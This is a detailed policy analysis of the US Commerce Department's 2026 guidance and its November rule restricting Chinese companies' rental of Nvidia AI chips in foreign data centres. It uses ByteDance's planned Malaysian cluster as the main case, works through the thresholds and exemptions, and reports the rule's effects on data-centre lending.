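The guidance may even have made renting chips more attractive. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times said one way Chinese companies could respond was to use cloud services that offer advanced chips. He also expected them to use more intermediaries, and thought American officials would have trouble proving who ultimately owned an overseas buyer.

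### A clarification or an admission

A BIS spokesperson said the bureau was "clarifying export license requirements that have been in place since 2023", according to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* (2026). An Nvidia official said the guidance changed nothing for the company because the department had already imposed the requirement on it in a letter.

Critics thought the guidance showed that Chinese companies had been able to buy Blackwell chips abroad without a licence. BIS published it after an unsigned paper dated 29 May had circulated in Washington with the warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". McGuire, the former State Department official who had signed the February letter supporting the Remote Access Security Act, wrote that Chinese companies had been buying the chips, "very likely at scale". A single anonymous source in the chip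 industry estimated that they had bought hundreds of thousands, which would be several times the number in ByteDance's planned cluster.

Nvidia's statement does not rule out such sales. A letter to Nvidia would have restricted Nvidia, but server makers and distributors that had bought its chips may not have received one. Trump administration officials worried that Chinese companies had legally bought Blackwell servers through overseas subsidiaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, which names none of the officials.

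BIS had some support for calling this a clarification, because its January policy on H200s had already included the headquarters test. But that policy covered how BIS would judge applications, and exporters were asking who had to apply. BIS's reassurance to data centres also suggests that it knew or suspected that some of them had received chips without the necessary licences. The requirement probably existed throughout, as BIS maintained, but for about a year the bureau had left companies with good reason to doubt that it would enforce it.

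### Warren and Kim, and Moolenaar

Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, attacked the administration on 1 June, the day after BIS published the guidance (Alper, 2026, *Sens. Warren and Kim blast Trump*). In *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure*, they said the administration's failure to update the rules over a year and a half "may have inadvertently allowed" the most advanced American chips to reach Chinese companies. They accused Lutnick of "reckless mismanagement" of BIS and called on him to testify before the Senate Banking Committee. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters.

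The senators also said that the department could close the loophole "today" by issuing "clear and comprehensive guidance", although it had just issued guidance on the subject. They presumably thought that guidance inadequate, but did not say what was missing. They may have meant a gap that McGuire said BIS had left in the checks that contract chipmakers, such as Taiwan's TSMC, must make to avoid producing advanced chips for Chinese front companies. The senators' suggestion that chips were flowing to the Chinese military went beyond the evidence in the guidance, which does not identify any buyers.

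John Moolenaar praised the same document a day later, saying the administration was "right to close this loophole" because Chinese companies everywhere are "subject to the CCP's national security laws" (Moolenaar, 2026). He also promoted his SCALE Act as a complement that would set a clear standard for export controls. His praise does not fit well with BIS's account that it had enforced the requirement since 2023, because in that case there would have been no loophole to close. Warren and Kim also held that there had been a loophole, but they blamed the administration for it, while Moolenaar credited the administration with closing it.

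Moolenaar also said that a Chinese company abroad should never "get ahold of" chips that its parent could not legally buy. That principle would have ruled out ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani if applied to use as well as ownership. But his statement and the senators' were about sales, and neither mentioned ByteDance or renting chips.

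## The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 16 November 2026, BIS filed an interim final rule that extended the headquarters test from companies that buy advanced chips to companies that rent them. The rule took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. It also needs a licence for most shipments of such chips to Malaysia and four other countries, regardless of who will use them. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would fall under both requirements.

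BIS may still change the details, because an interim final rule takes effect before the public can comment on it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster. Some press accounts confused the dates. Inquisitr reported in *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) that the rule would take effect in 90 days, but suppliers had to comply from 19 November. The 90 days apply to data centres that already had large Chinese customers and want to keep them.

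### When a supplier needs a licence

BIS added an end-use control on remote access as a new section of the Export Administration Regulations, 744.24. A company must apply before it exports, re-exports or transfers goods within a foreign country if all of the following are true:

- The goods are advanced AI chips, computers containing them, or related software and technology.
- They are going to a data centre that will provide "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power.
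- That computing power is "to or for" a company that has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent does.
- The supplier has "knowledge" of this, which in export law includes awareness of a high probability.

The new control depends on where the customer has its headquarters, and the data centre can be in any foreign country. It therefore covers a data centre in Norway that rents chips to ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the rule as covering data centres "in arms-embargoed nations", but BIS already restricted shipments to those countries.

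The word "indirect" makes it harder to hide a Chinese customer behind a reseller. If Aolani rented its B200s to a Singapore company that passed the access on to ByteDance, and the supplier knew about the arrangement, the supplier would still need a licence. The word "for" presumably also covers a contractor that trains a model on ByteDance's behalf and then delivers it.

Suppliers cannot avoid the rule by putting the chips into a foreign-made machine, because a server assembled in Taiwan around Nvidia chips gets the same treatment as the chips themselves. US export rules usually exempt foreign products with only a small share of controlled American parts, but Morrison Foerster points out that this exemption does not apply here.

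BIS also expects data centres and exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. In January, CM Trade Law had told companies to prepare to verify customers and record individual transactions if the Remote Access Security Act became law. The November rule gave companies that supply foreign data centres a reason to do much of this even without the act.

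BIS will review applications under the rule case by case and may approve some, although ABC News' headline *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) makes the rule sound like a ban. Sales to Chinese companies' foreign units face a presumption of denial, but section 744.24 sets no such presumption for chips that a cloud company wants to rent to them. BIS did not go as far as Representative Huizenga, who had told the House that a company unable to buy a chip should not be able to rent it either.

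A reasonable argument for the difference is that a cloud company that keeps the chips can cut off a tenant who breaks the terms of a licence, and BIS could make such terms a condition of approval, as it did for H200s. But case-by-case review also lets officials approve very large rentals, and BIS did not state a size above which it would refuse.

### How many chips the threshold allows

BIS defined a "significant volume" as more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Chips process shorter numbers faster, so multiplying by bit length gives the same chip a similar TPP at different levels of precision.

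According to Nvidia's specifications, a B200 can perform about 4,500 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 4,500 × 8, or 36,000. It performs about half as many operations on 16-bit numbers, so the TPP is again 36,000. In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, the chips run somewhat faster. Each performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 40,000 per chip. Nvidia's brochures often list speeds twice as high, based on the assumption that the chip can skip many zeros in the data, but the export rules do not count that gain.

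Exporters calculate the aggregate by "adding the TPP for each integrated circuit", according to the licence application instructions reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that republishes US trade regulations. A data centre therefore reaches 12,000,000 with about 333 B200s at a TPP of 36,000 each, or with 300 at 40,000. Four full racks, or 288 chips, stay below the threshold at either value, and a fifth exceeds it.

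The 36,000 chips planned for Malaysia have an aggregate TPP of about 1.3 billion at the lower value and 1.44 billion at the higher one. That is between 108 and 120 times the threshold. The other large rentals that became public were smaller, but they exceed it easily too:

| Customer and place | Reported Blackwell chips | Multiple of the threshold, at 36,000 TPP a chip |
|---|---:|---:|
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 | 108 |
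| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 45 |
| ByteDance, Indonesia (under consideration in March) | more than 7,000 | 21 |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 7 |
| ByteDance, Norway | more than 2,000 | 6 |

Tan had doubted that INF Tech's 2,300 chips were enough to train a new frontier model. The threshold is a seventh of that number, so it allows academic projects and small companies' work but nothing close to ByteDance's plan. It may be lower than BIS needs to stop frontier training, but BIS also wrote that it wanted to prevent the running of advanced models, which takes fewer chips.

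TPP measures speed, not the total amount of work. It appears that a Chinese company could rent 250 B200s continuously for five years without triggering the rule, while renting 500 for a weekend would trigger it despite providing far less computing. But a limit based on speed is easier to apply, since the supplier can count the chips before shipping them and does not have to predict how long anyone will use them.

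### Splitting the chips between sites

A cloud company might try to stay below the threshold by putting 300 chips in each of many buildings. BIS therefore adds together the computing power in "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two buildings on opposite sides of Malaysia can count as one data centre if the company runs them together.

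To get 36,000 B200s without exceeding the threshold anywhere, ByteDance would need at least 109 sites with no such links. That would be expensive, and the chips could not easily train a single large model together, because they would have to exchange data constantly. The arrangement would be more practical for answering users' questions, because each request needs only a small part of a cluster and separate groups of chips can run their own copies of a model.

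The rule is less clear about how to count several tenants at one site. In its explanation, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in others. If five unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 B200s in the same building, each is below the threshold but together they are above it. A cautious supplier would add up the computing power of all five.

Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from what they sell to others. When customers share a pool of machines, an operator may struggle to show how much of it Chinese customers can access. The firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important subjects in the public comments.

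### The Malaysian cluster before and after delivery

The rule's effect on Aolani's cluster depends on whether the chips have arrived and when ByteDance started using them. A supplier needs a licence for any racks it has yet to ship. Nvidia and Aivres could hardly deny knowing that ByteDance was the tenant, since Aolani already leased servers to it and press reports had described the whole plan.

Morrison Foerster describes a conditional 30-day exception for shipments already en route when the rule took effect. These shipments have until 21 December 2026 to arrive, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The exception would help with racks on a ship to Malaysia but not those still in a factory.

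If the racks are in Malaysia but ByteDance has not started using them, Aolani itself may need the licence. The requirement covers later changes of use, and whoever makes the transfer must apply, whether that is the data centre's owner, its operator or someone else. If Aolani first rented its chips to a bank in Kuala Lumpur and then reassigned them to ByteDance, it would need permission for the change, even though the chips would not move. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original export.

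A change of ownership could have the same effect. If a Chinese company buys a Singapore start-up that is renting 1,000 B200s, the start-up's ultimate parent is now in China. The data centre is then providing computing power to a company that meets the headquarters test, even if the chips and the work haven't changed. An operator therefore has to keep checking its customers after they have signed.

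If ByteDance was already using a significant volume of Aolani's chips before 19 November, Aolani must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, a deadline AIAIAI.FYI gives as 17 February 2027. BIS wrote that the data centre must "obtain" the licence, so applying by then is not enough, and a cloud company also depends on how fast officials work. The deadline comes about four weeks after the comment period ends, which leaves BIS little time to revise the threshold before existing providers have to comply.

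BIS set an unusual penalty for missing the deadline, writing that the data centre would "face future export restrictions". It did not write that the data centre must cut off its Chinese customers or pay a fine. The penalty may not deter a company that never intends to buy another American chip. Aolani is more vulnerable because it planned to add 22,000 GPUs in early 2027 and would need spare parts and support for the ones it has.

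The deadline probably applied to Aolani even if the Blackwell cluster had never started operating. Aolani had leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, and about 760 H100s are enough to reach the threshold. In March, Aolani was operating about $100 million worth of hardware. Even if each H100 cost as much as the newer Blackwell equipment, estimated at about $70,000 a chip, that amount would buy about 1,400 of them. ByteDance would have passed the threshold by renting a little over half.

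### TikTok's feed and ByteDance's other software

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems" from the control on remote access, giving online retailers and social media companies as examples. It wrote that these systems "do not pose the same national security threat". A recommender system predicts what a person will want to watch or buy and puts it near the top of the screen. ByteDance built its business on such systems, so the exemption matters more to it than to most Chinese AI companies.

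The software that recommends videos on TikTok is almost exactly BIS's example. The exemption should cover both its training and its daily operation, because a recommender needs constant retraining as tastes change. The same reasoning applies to recommending products in TikTok's online shop, and probably to selecting advertisements, though an advertisement is shown partly because a company paid for it.

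The exemption would not cover research on the models behind ByteDance's chatbots and video generators, even if the company hoped to use the results in TikTok later. These models produce new text and images, and a large model that can write computer code or plan a task for a user has many more possible applications than a video feed. The Malaysian cluster was reportedly planned for AI research and development and for meeting demand from customers worldwide. Neither purpose describes a recommender system, so the exemption would probably have covered little of the plan.

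Other uses are harder to classify. ByteDance might train a general model to understand videos and use its output to improve recommendations. The model would be part of a recommender system, but engineers could also put it in a chatbot. Software that removes violent videos before anyone sees them runs on the same platform but does not recommend anything.

Enforcement is also difficult because the same chips can run different tasks. ByteDance could tell Aolani that it needed 5,000 B200s for TikTok's feed, then use them at night to train a chatbot, and Aolani probably could not see the change. Aolani could limit the software that ByteDance may install, monitor the machines more closely or ask for a written promise, which would be the cheapest option but the least reliable.

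BIS may have accepted this risk because the alternative would have hurt ordinary commerce. Chinese retailers and social networks serve customers worldwide, and a recommender works better when its computers are close to the users. But the exemption also lets ByteDance move its recommendation work to rented chips abroad and keep its computers in China for training models. ByteDance could then increase its total computing power for AI research without breaking the rule.

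### The licence requirement for five countries

Under the second new requirement, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. BIS chose these countries because it sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, which suggests it was thinking mainly of smuggling. The rule covers renting through a separate control.

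In March, exports of Nvidia chips to Malaysia typically went ahead without a licence. Now Aolani's suppliers would need one for any new B200s in Malaysia, even if ByteDance cancelled its contract and a Malaysian university took its place. BIS exempted recommender systems only from the control on remote access, so chips for a Malaysian cluster used only for TikTok's feed would still need a licence under the country requirement.

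Companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent headquartered there, are exempt from the country requirement if the supplier meets reporting conditions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these as monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore install B200s in Malaysia without waiting for permission, while Aolani cannot. BIS presumably trusts American companies more because it can more easily inspect their records and take them to court.

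The exemption doesn't allow an American company to take over the ByteDance contract. If the company planned to rent ByteDance more than about 330 B200s in Malaysia, its supplier would still need a licence under section 744.24, which applies separately from the requirement the exemption covers.

Japan and Norway are not on the list, so Tencent's Japanese provider and ByteDance's Norwegian provider can keep importing chips for other customers without a country licence. Aolani also plans to expand into the Philippines, which is not on the list either. The company could install new chips there more easily than in Malaysia, as long as it did not use them to serve large Chinese customers.

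BIS prepared for such moves. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The bureau also wrote that it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and it listed possible responses:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for its chips
- a lower status in the US export control system
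- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved

With the first of these, the United States could make a government pay for weak enforcement through its trade in unrelated goods.

The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. It leaves chip foundries and packagers fewer ways to show that an advanced chip made for a designer in a restricted location is not a data-centre chip.

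### Control of a service through its hardware

Under the November rule, BIS still licenses the movement or transfer of a chip, but whether a licence is needed depends on the service the chip will provide. The rule does not reverse BIS's position, held since 2009, that renting out computing power is not an export, although AIAIAI.FYI's summary describes it as "treating remote access to powerful AI chips as an export".

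Export controls have long taken account of how a buyer will use a product. A government can require a licence for an ordinary pump if the buyer will use it in a chemical weapons plant, without regulating everything that happens in the plant. Similarly, BIS can block shipments of Nvidia's chips to a data centre because of the data centre's customers. In April, the House Select Committee on the CCP had recommended this kind of end-use restriction for foreign data centres.

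This method works best before the chips leave the supplier, when Nvidia wants to make the sale and has the paperwork, and BIS can stop the delivery. After delivery, BIS has to treat a new use or user as a transfer, or threaten the owner's future supplies. Existing providers are in an especially awkward position, because BIS is asking them to get a license for something that may involve no new shipment or change of customer. Morrison Foerster thinks the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements are contestable.

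The November rule makes the Remote Access Security Act less urgent for a deal like ByteDance's, but the bill would still add several things.

| | November rule | Remote Access Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Requires licences now | Would let BIS require them |
| Activity that needs a licence | Export, re-export or foreign transfer of the chip | Remote use of the item |
| Chips that stay in the United States | Not covered | Could be covered |
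| Products | Advanced chips, computers containing them, and related software and technology | Anything under US export jurisdiction in the House text, and items on the Commerce Control List in the Senate text |
| Small rentals | Exempt up to 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | No exemption in either text, though BIS could create one |

The November rule's most important gap is for chips in the United States. An American provider could rent ByteDance 36,000 B200s in Virginia without a licence, although sending the same chips abroad for ByteDance would require one.

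An American provider might refuse such a contract for fear of what Congress or BIS would do next, and it would also have to consider the existing rules on help for weapons programmes and military intelligence. But it is odd for a rule meant to keep Chinese companies from using American chips to be stricter about a building in Malaysia than about one in Virginia. American officials can inspect the Virginia site more easily, which is a reason to give it different conditions, but a model trained there would be just as useful to its Chinese owner.

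The BIS rule is stricter than the Senate bill in one respect, because it depends on where the company receiving the computing power is headquartered, regardless of where its engineers work. The bill does not cover users inside the United States, such as ByteDance's engineers in San Jose.

The bill could also put more responsibility on the customer. Under section 744.24, the supplier or the data centre applies for the licence, and ByteDance does not have to. If BIS could require a licence for remote use, it could also punish a company for using chips remotely without one. Latham & Watkins advised both cloud users and providers to prepare for the bill, though providers would still have most of the information that BIS needs.

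Opposition to the bill had come partly from foreign governments and industry groups. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that they were wary of a sweeping new power over an international service. BIS is using its existing power on a narrower range of products, but it is still regulating business far outside the United States. A Norwegian company may need American permission to serve a Singapore customer with equipment in Norway, because the chips are American and the customer's parent is Chinese. Congress could pass a law to settle whether BIS has the legal authority to do this, but that would not remove the objection to American control over services abroad.

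Even if Congress passed the bill, a later administration could repeal the November rule, as BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, or approve every application. Both versions of the bill leave those decisions to the executive branch.

### Who wrote the rule, and why it came in November

BIS said in the press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy in the White House, had ordered and written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS still has to administer the rule, and it named its own officials as the contacts for questions.

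The statement suggests that the White House and Treasury took control of the policy, or at least that the Commerce Department wanted people to think so. Commerce may have been trying to avoid blame from companies that would lose business, or the White House may have wanted credit for acting where Commerce had been slow. BIS did not explain the wording, so these motives are guesses.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November, four days before BIS released the rule. According to Inquisitr, which cites The Hill, he had acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed. Stan reports that US officials suspect Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company that Senator Cotton and Representative Huizenga mentioned in March, of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule "the first policy response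 to the scandal".

That account is probably right about the date of release but wrong about the origin of the rule, because officials were working on remote access more than two months before the resignation. By late August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that a rule was in preparation and that officials might share it with industry as early as September. The headline called it a "cut-down AI diffusion rule", which suggests that country-based licences were also under discussion.

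The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* was online by the day Huang resigned. Two people familiar with the process told the publication that the department was finishing the rule, and the article added that the rule could help Commerce answer its critics. This fits the idea that Commerce had been working on the text for some time and the scandal gave it a reason to hurry. It fits less well with the claim that Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, unless they took over a draft that Commerce had begun.

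The scandal may have changed the rule's contents as well as its date. Morrison Foerster writes that some parts were generally expected and others were not. The licence requirement for Singapore fits the suspicions about Megaspeed, since it would let BIS examine shipments to a company there before they left. It also fits the older smuggling cases that lawmakers listed in March. The control on Chinese tenants is a less natural response to the scandal, because the main suspicion about Megaspeed was that it had passed chips on.

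There is less evidence that ByteDance's deal prompted the rule. BIS does not name ByteDance or Aolani in its summary, its opening explanation of the new controls or the press release. It describes a general problem with foreign data centres, which officials could already have learned of by March from INF Tech's rental in Indonesia and Tencent's in Japan. The size of the Malaysian cluster may have made the problem look more urgent, but none of the reports on the rule's preparation identifies the deal as a cause.

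## Reactions to the rule and its first effects on ByteDance

Within two days of the rule's publication on 16 November, bankers had stopped work on a $480 million loan to Aolani for Nvidia chips that ByteDance would use in Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance* (2026). Aolani had only recently begun inviting banks to join the loan, which the Singapore bank DBS was arranging. DBS declined to comment.

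Bankers at five lenders discussed pulling out of the loan to Aolani, or not joining it, because they feared violating the new restrictions. The fear was reasonable, since General Prohibition 10 can apply to a bank that knowingly finances chips shipped without a required licence. The banks also risked not being repaid, because if BIS refused a licence, Aolani would have no new chips to rent out and no rent to repay them with.

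A spokesperson for Aolani said the company was "pro-actively working with regulators and our financing partners" to deliver the project in compliance with the rule. The statement does not mention a licence application. Aolani had also promised in March to follow all applicable export rules, but it could probably do so then without asking BIS for anything. By 26 November CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial portal, described the loan as facing additional questions from banks. That sounds milder than a freeze, but the difference may only be in wording.

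### How much of the cluster existed

It is unclear how many of the 36,000 B200s Aolani had installed by November. The loan shows only that ByteDance was expecting chips that Aolani had not yet paid for. At the March estimate of roughly $70,000 for each chip and its equipment, the $480 million loan would buy about 6,900 chips. That is about a fifth of the cluster reported in March, or a little under a third of the 22,000 GPUs Aolani planned to add in early 2027. The loan could have been for either, and the order may have been larger, because lenders often finance only part of the cost.

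Aolani apparently had about 26,000 GPUs before that expansion, based on its September figures, so much of the cluster may already have been in place. However, the total could include older H100s and chips still on order.

During the 90-day period for existing providers, ByteDance can keep using any chips it was already renting from Aolani, so the pause mainly affects its future computing power.

By early December, cloud companies in the region were "scrambling to secure licences", according to *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The report names no company that had applied for one. Singtel, a Singapore telecommunications company, said it would work with the Singapore government to obtain the necessary clearance and licences.

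### Other loans

Aolani's loan was one of the smaller ones in trouble. CFi.CN and AsiaOne describe these cases:

| Borrower or project | Size of loan | Reported effect |
|---|---:|---|
| Bridge Data Centres, owned by Bain Capital | $6.6 billion | Delayed checks on the deal |
| Zankore, Indonesia | up to $3.1 billion | No progress in bringing in more lenders; no money drawn |
| PaleBlueDot, for a site in South Korea | about $600 million | Questions about whether it needs a licence |
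| Aolani, Malaysia | $480 million | Additional questions from banks |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | One bank dropped out |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | One fund dropped out |

*US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 25 November on four troubled loans totalling $7.8 billion. The loans to Bridge, Aolani, Digital Halo and the Thai data centre add up to almost exactly that amount, and Bridge's makes up about 85 percent of it. Bloomberg reported no cancelled deals. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reported that Citi and JPMorgan had also added terms about US chip exports to a loan for Bridge.

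Some of these projects have little obvious connection to ByteDance. Nvidia is developing Zankore with Nokia and the Indonesian telecom company Indosat, and AsiaOne mentions no Chinese tenant. Zankore's lenders still wanted to know whether the chips could legally be shipped to Indonesia, because the licence requirement for the five listed countries applies regardless of the tenant. PaleBlueDot is an American company and its site is in South Korea, which is not on the list, but the site is meant to serve Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. Whether it needs a licence depends on how much computing power Xiaohongshu will use, and perhaps on whether it will use it only to recommend posts.

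The rule could also affect ByteDance through other suppliers. DayOne, its largest data centre provider, suspended plans for a US stock market listing, according to CFi.CN. People in the industry told the outlet that the rule would slow data centre construction considerably but not stop it.

AsiaOne also found that banks were more cautious but had not retreated. Borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9 billion for data centres between January and 2 December, 45 percent more than in 2025. Nearly all of that period came before the rule, so the figure doesn't show whether banks still want to lend as much. The French bank Natixis counted $48 billion of syndicated loans (loans shared by several banks) for data centres in Southeast Asia since 2023, and put the loans to projects with Chinese owners and tenants at $3.6 billion. If that count is right, most of the lending could continue without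 Chinese customers. But Bridge's loan alone is larger than $3.6 billion, and CFi.CN lists it among loans for data centres connected with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Natixis's count may therefore leave out many projects that depend less directly on Chinese tenants.

### Nvidia's position since March

Nvidia had begun to retreat from its March defence of overseas clouds before the rule came out. By 3 November it was telling its data centre partners to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026).

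Aolani might have had trouble meeting that condition. Aolani planned to have 48,000 GPUs in 2027, and if ByteDance used 36,000 of them, it would be using three-quarters of the total. Nscale, which owns the Norwegian data centre, would also have failed it, based on its 2025 figures.

Nvidia's cap restricts the proportion of a cloud company's chips that ByteDance can rent, while the BIS rule restricts the number. Under the cap, a company with 100,000 B200s could rent 49,000 of them to ByteDance, more than the whole Malaysian plan. Under the rule, the company's supplier would need a licence once ByteDance rented more than about 333. The cap does more to stop small companies from operating mainly to serve one Chinese customer, as Aolani was suspected of doing.

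After the rule, companies selling Nvidia's chips told neoclouds, the companies like Aolani that buy the chips and rent them out, that they would not supply any GPUs if even part of the capacity went to Chinese firms. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a CNBC report of late November. The sellers' condition is stricter than the rule, which permits small rentals, and larger ones with a licence. Sellers may find it easier to refuse all Chinese tenants than to measure how much each one uses, especially when other buyers are waiting.

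Nvidia's board also created a committee on national security and export controls on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule. The company's trade compliance staff will report directly to the committee, according to *Nvidia rules out Huang’s return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the committee might lead Nvidia to restrict itself and gradually lose its competitive edge. Nvidia had made a similar argument about export controls in March.

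On the same day, Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, while analysts had expected about $125 billion (The Straits Times, *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future*, 2026). The forecast assumed no sales of data centre chips to China, which fits the view that Nvidia can find other buyers when Chinese customers lose access. This is weak evidence, though, because one quarter is too short to show whether cloud companies in Asia will turn to other suppliers, which was Nvidia's more serious warning.

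These steps do not show whether Nvidia has changed its mind about the law. It could still believe the March arrangement was legal but have decided that the political damage from defending such deals now outweighed the benefit.

### Malaysia

On 18 November, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centre operators should follow the new restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The country had attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021. Johari was also seeking clarification from Washington about licensing and about data centres that provide services to third parties, as Aolani does for ByteDance. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the government would notify all 117 approved data centre projects once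 it had the official requirements.

A day later, a deputy minister said Malaysia would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports with help from customs and enforcement agencies (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*). Such a review is aimed at chip smuggling rather than chip rental.

On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia had concerns about the restrictions and would not agree to conditions that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. But he was prepared to accept a condition that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

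Anwar was mostly talking about chip manufacturing, whereas the November rule covers the chips that data centres import and who uses them. A Chinese company can still invest in Malaysia under the rule, and BIS did not ask for Malaysian-made chips to go only to the United States. His statement therefore gives little indication of whether Malaysia would help BIS enforce the limits on ByteDance. But he stressed that Malaysia needed American investment and mentioned a $15 billion Google project, so he had good reason to avoid a dispute over one Chinese tenant.

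### Congress and ByteDance

Moolenaar had welcomed the rule, but Congress kept pursuing the issue. The Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang on 3 December, and that week congressional leaders were preparing to add language on remote access to the annual defence bill.

ByteDance's response to the rule is unclear. Aolani answered questions about the loan, as it had about the cluster in March. ByteDance has less reason to speak publicly than Aolani, because the supplier or the data centre must apply for the licence, and a public complaint could make approval less likely.

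### Whether BIS can tell who is using the chips

BIS should find it easier to learn who owns the chips in Malaysia than who uses them. Suppliers now need a licence for most shipments there, so BIS will get a list of buyers from their applications. On 1 December Johari asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, and said Malaysia lacked the customer records it needed to enforce the controls, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). BIS could give Malaysia some of those names, although chips that arrived before the rule would be harder to trace.

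A list of who owns the chips does not show who rents access to them. Megaspeed, for example, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to Nvidia chips as well as passing chips on, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026).

Banks may help to fill this gap. Manoj Purush, who manages the Singapore office of the law firm Reed Smith, told Reuters that lenders might require a US licence before letting a borrower draw money to buy chips. He also expected data centre operators to ask customers who would use the computing power, and to make them report changes in use or ownership. Operators that do this will collect much of the information BIS wants from them.

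Aolani would also find it hard to borrow hundreds of millions of dollars without showing lenders a tenant able to pay rent for years, which makes ByteDance's name valuable. If ByteDance rented through an unknown company in Singapore, Aolani would have to explain how that company could afford thousands of B200s. A guarantee from ByteDance would solve the credit problem but leave a record connecting it to the chips. These checks would not stop an operator that pays in cash or borrows from a lender in China that does not care about US rules.

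### Whether ByteDance could split its chips between sites

Splitting chips between unlinked data centres would not help ByteDance much in Malaysia. Even if each site stayed below the threshold for remote access, a supplier would still need a licence to send new chips there unless the buyer was American. BIS could then see that many small applications came from related companies.

The method could work better in a country that is not on the list, such as Japan. The roughly 6,900 chips that Aolani's loan might have bought would need at least 21 separate sites there, each with its own power, staff and network connections. This arrangement would suit answering users' requests better than training large models. Sellers that refuse to supply any cloud with Chinese tenants would block even this plan, as long as they know who the tenants are.

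### Whether BIS will grant licences

Nobody outside the government yet knows how BIS will use its power to approve rentals case by case. Zankore's lenders were considering the possibility that BIS would delay, deny or later withdraw a licence. A withdrawal may worry a bank most, because the borrower would already have spent the money. Purush warned that an operator could lose a major customer and still have to pay for reserved electricity, construction and interest.

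Earlier in the year, BIS cleared ByteDance and other Chinese companies to buy H200s, so it would be strange to refuse all rentals of H100s and H200s in Malaysia, where American officials can put pressure on the owner. Aolani's older H100 lease therefore seems a better candidate for a licence than the B200 cluster. To license the Blackwell chips, BIS would have to explain why ByteDance could rent large numbers of a product that it was presumptively forbidden to buy.

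The scandal at Nvidia had also made approvals politically harder. If the Treasury Department and National Security Council want a say in individual licences as well as in the rule, decisions could take longer than the 90 days existing providers have.

### Where Chinese demand could go

Chinese companies were already looking beyond Southeast Asia. In early November CNBC reported that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had discussed renting more than 8,000 Blackwell chips from European neoclouds, mainly to run its models and possibly to train them, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Moonshot's Bid to Rent 8,000+ Nvidia Blackwell GPUs via Europe* (2026). The rule also covers data centres in Europe, and 8,000 B200s would be about 24 times its threshold. Moving to another foreign country therefore avoids the separate country licence but not the control on Chinese tenants, and only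 a data centre in the United States would avoid both.

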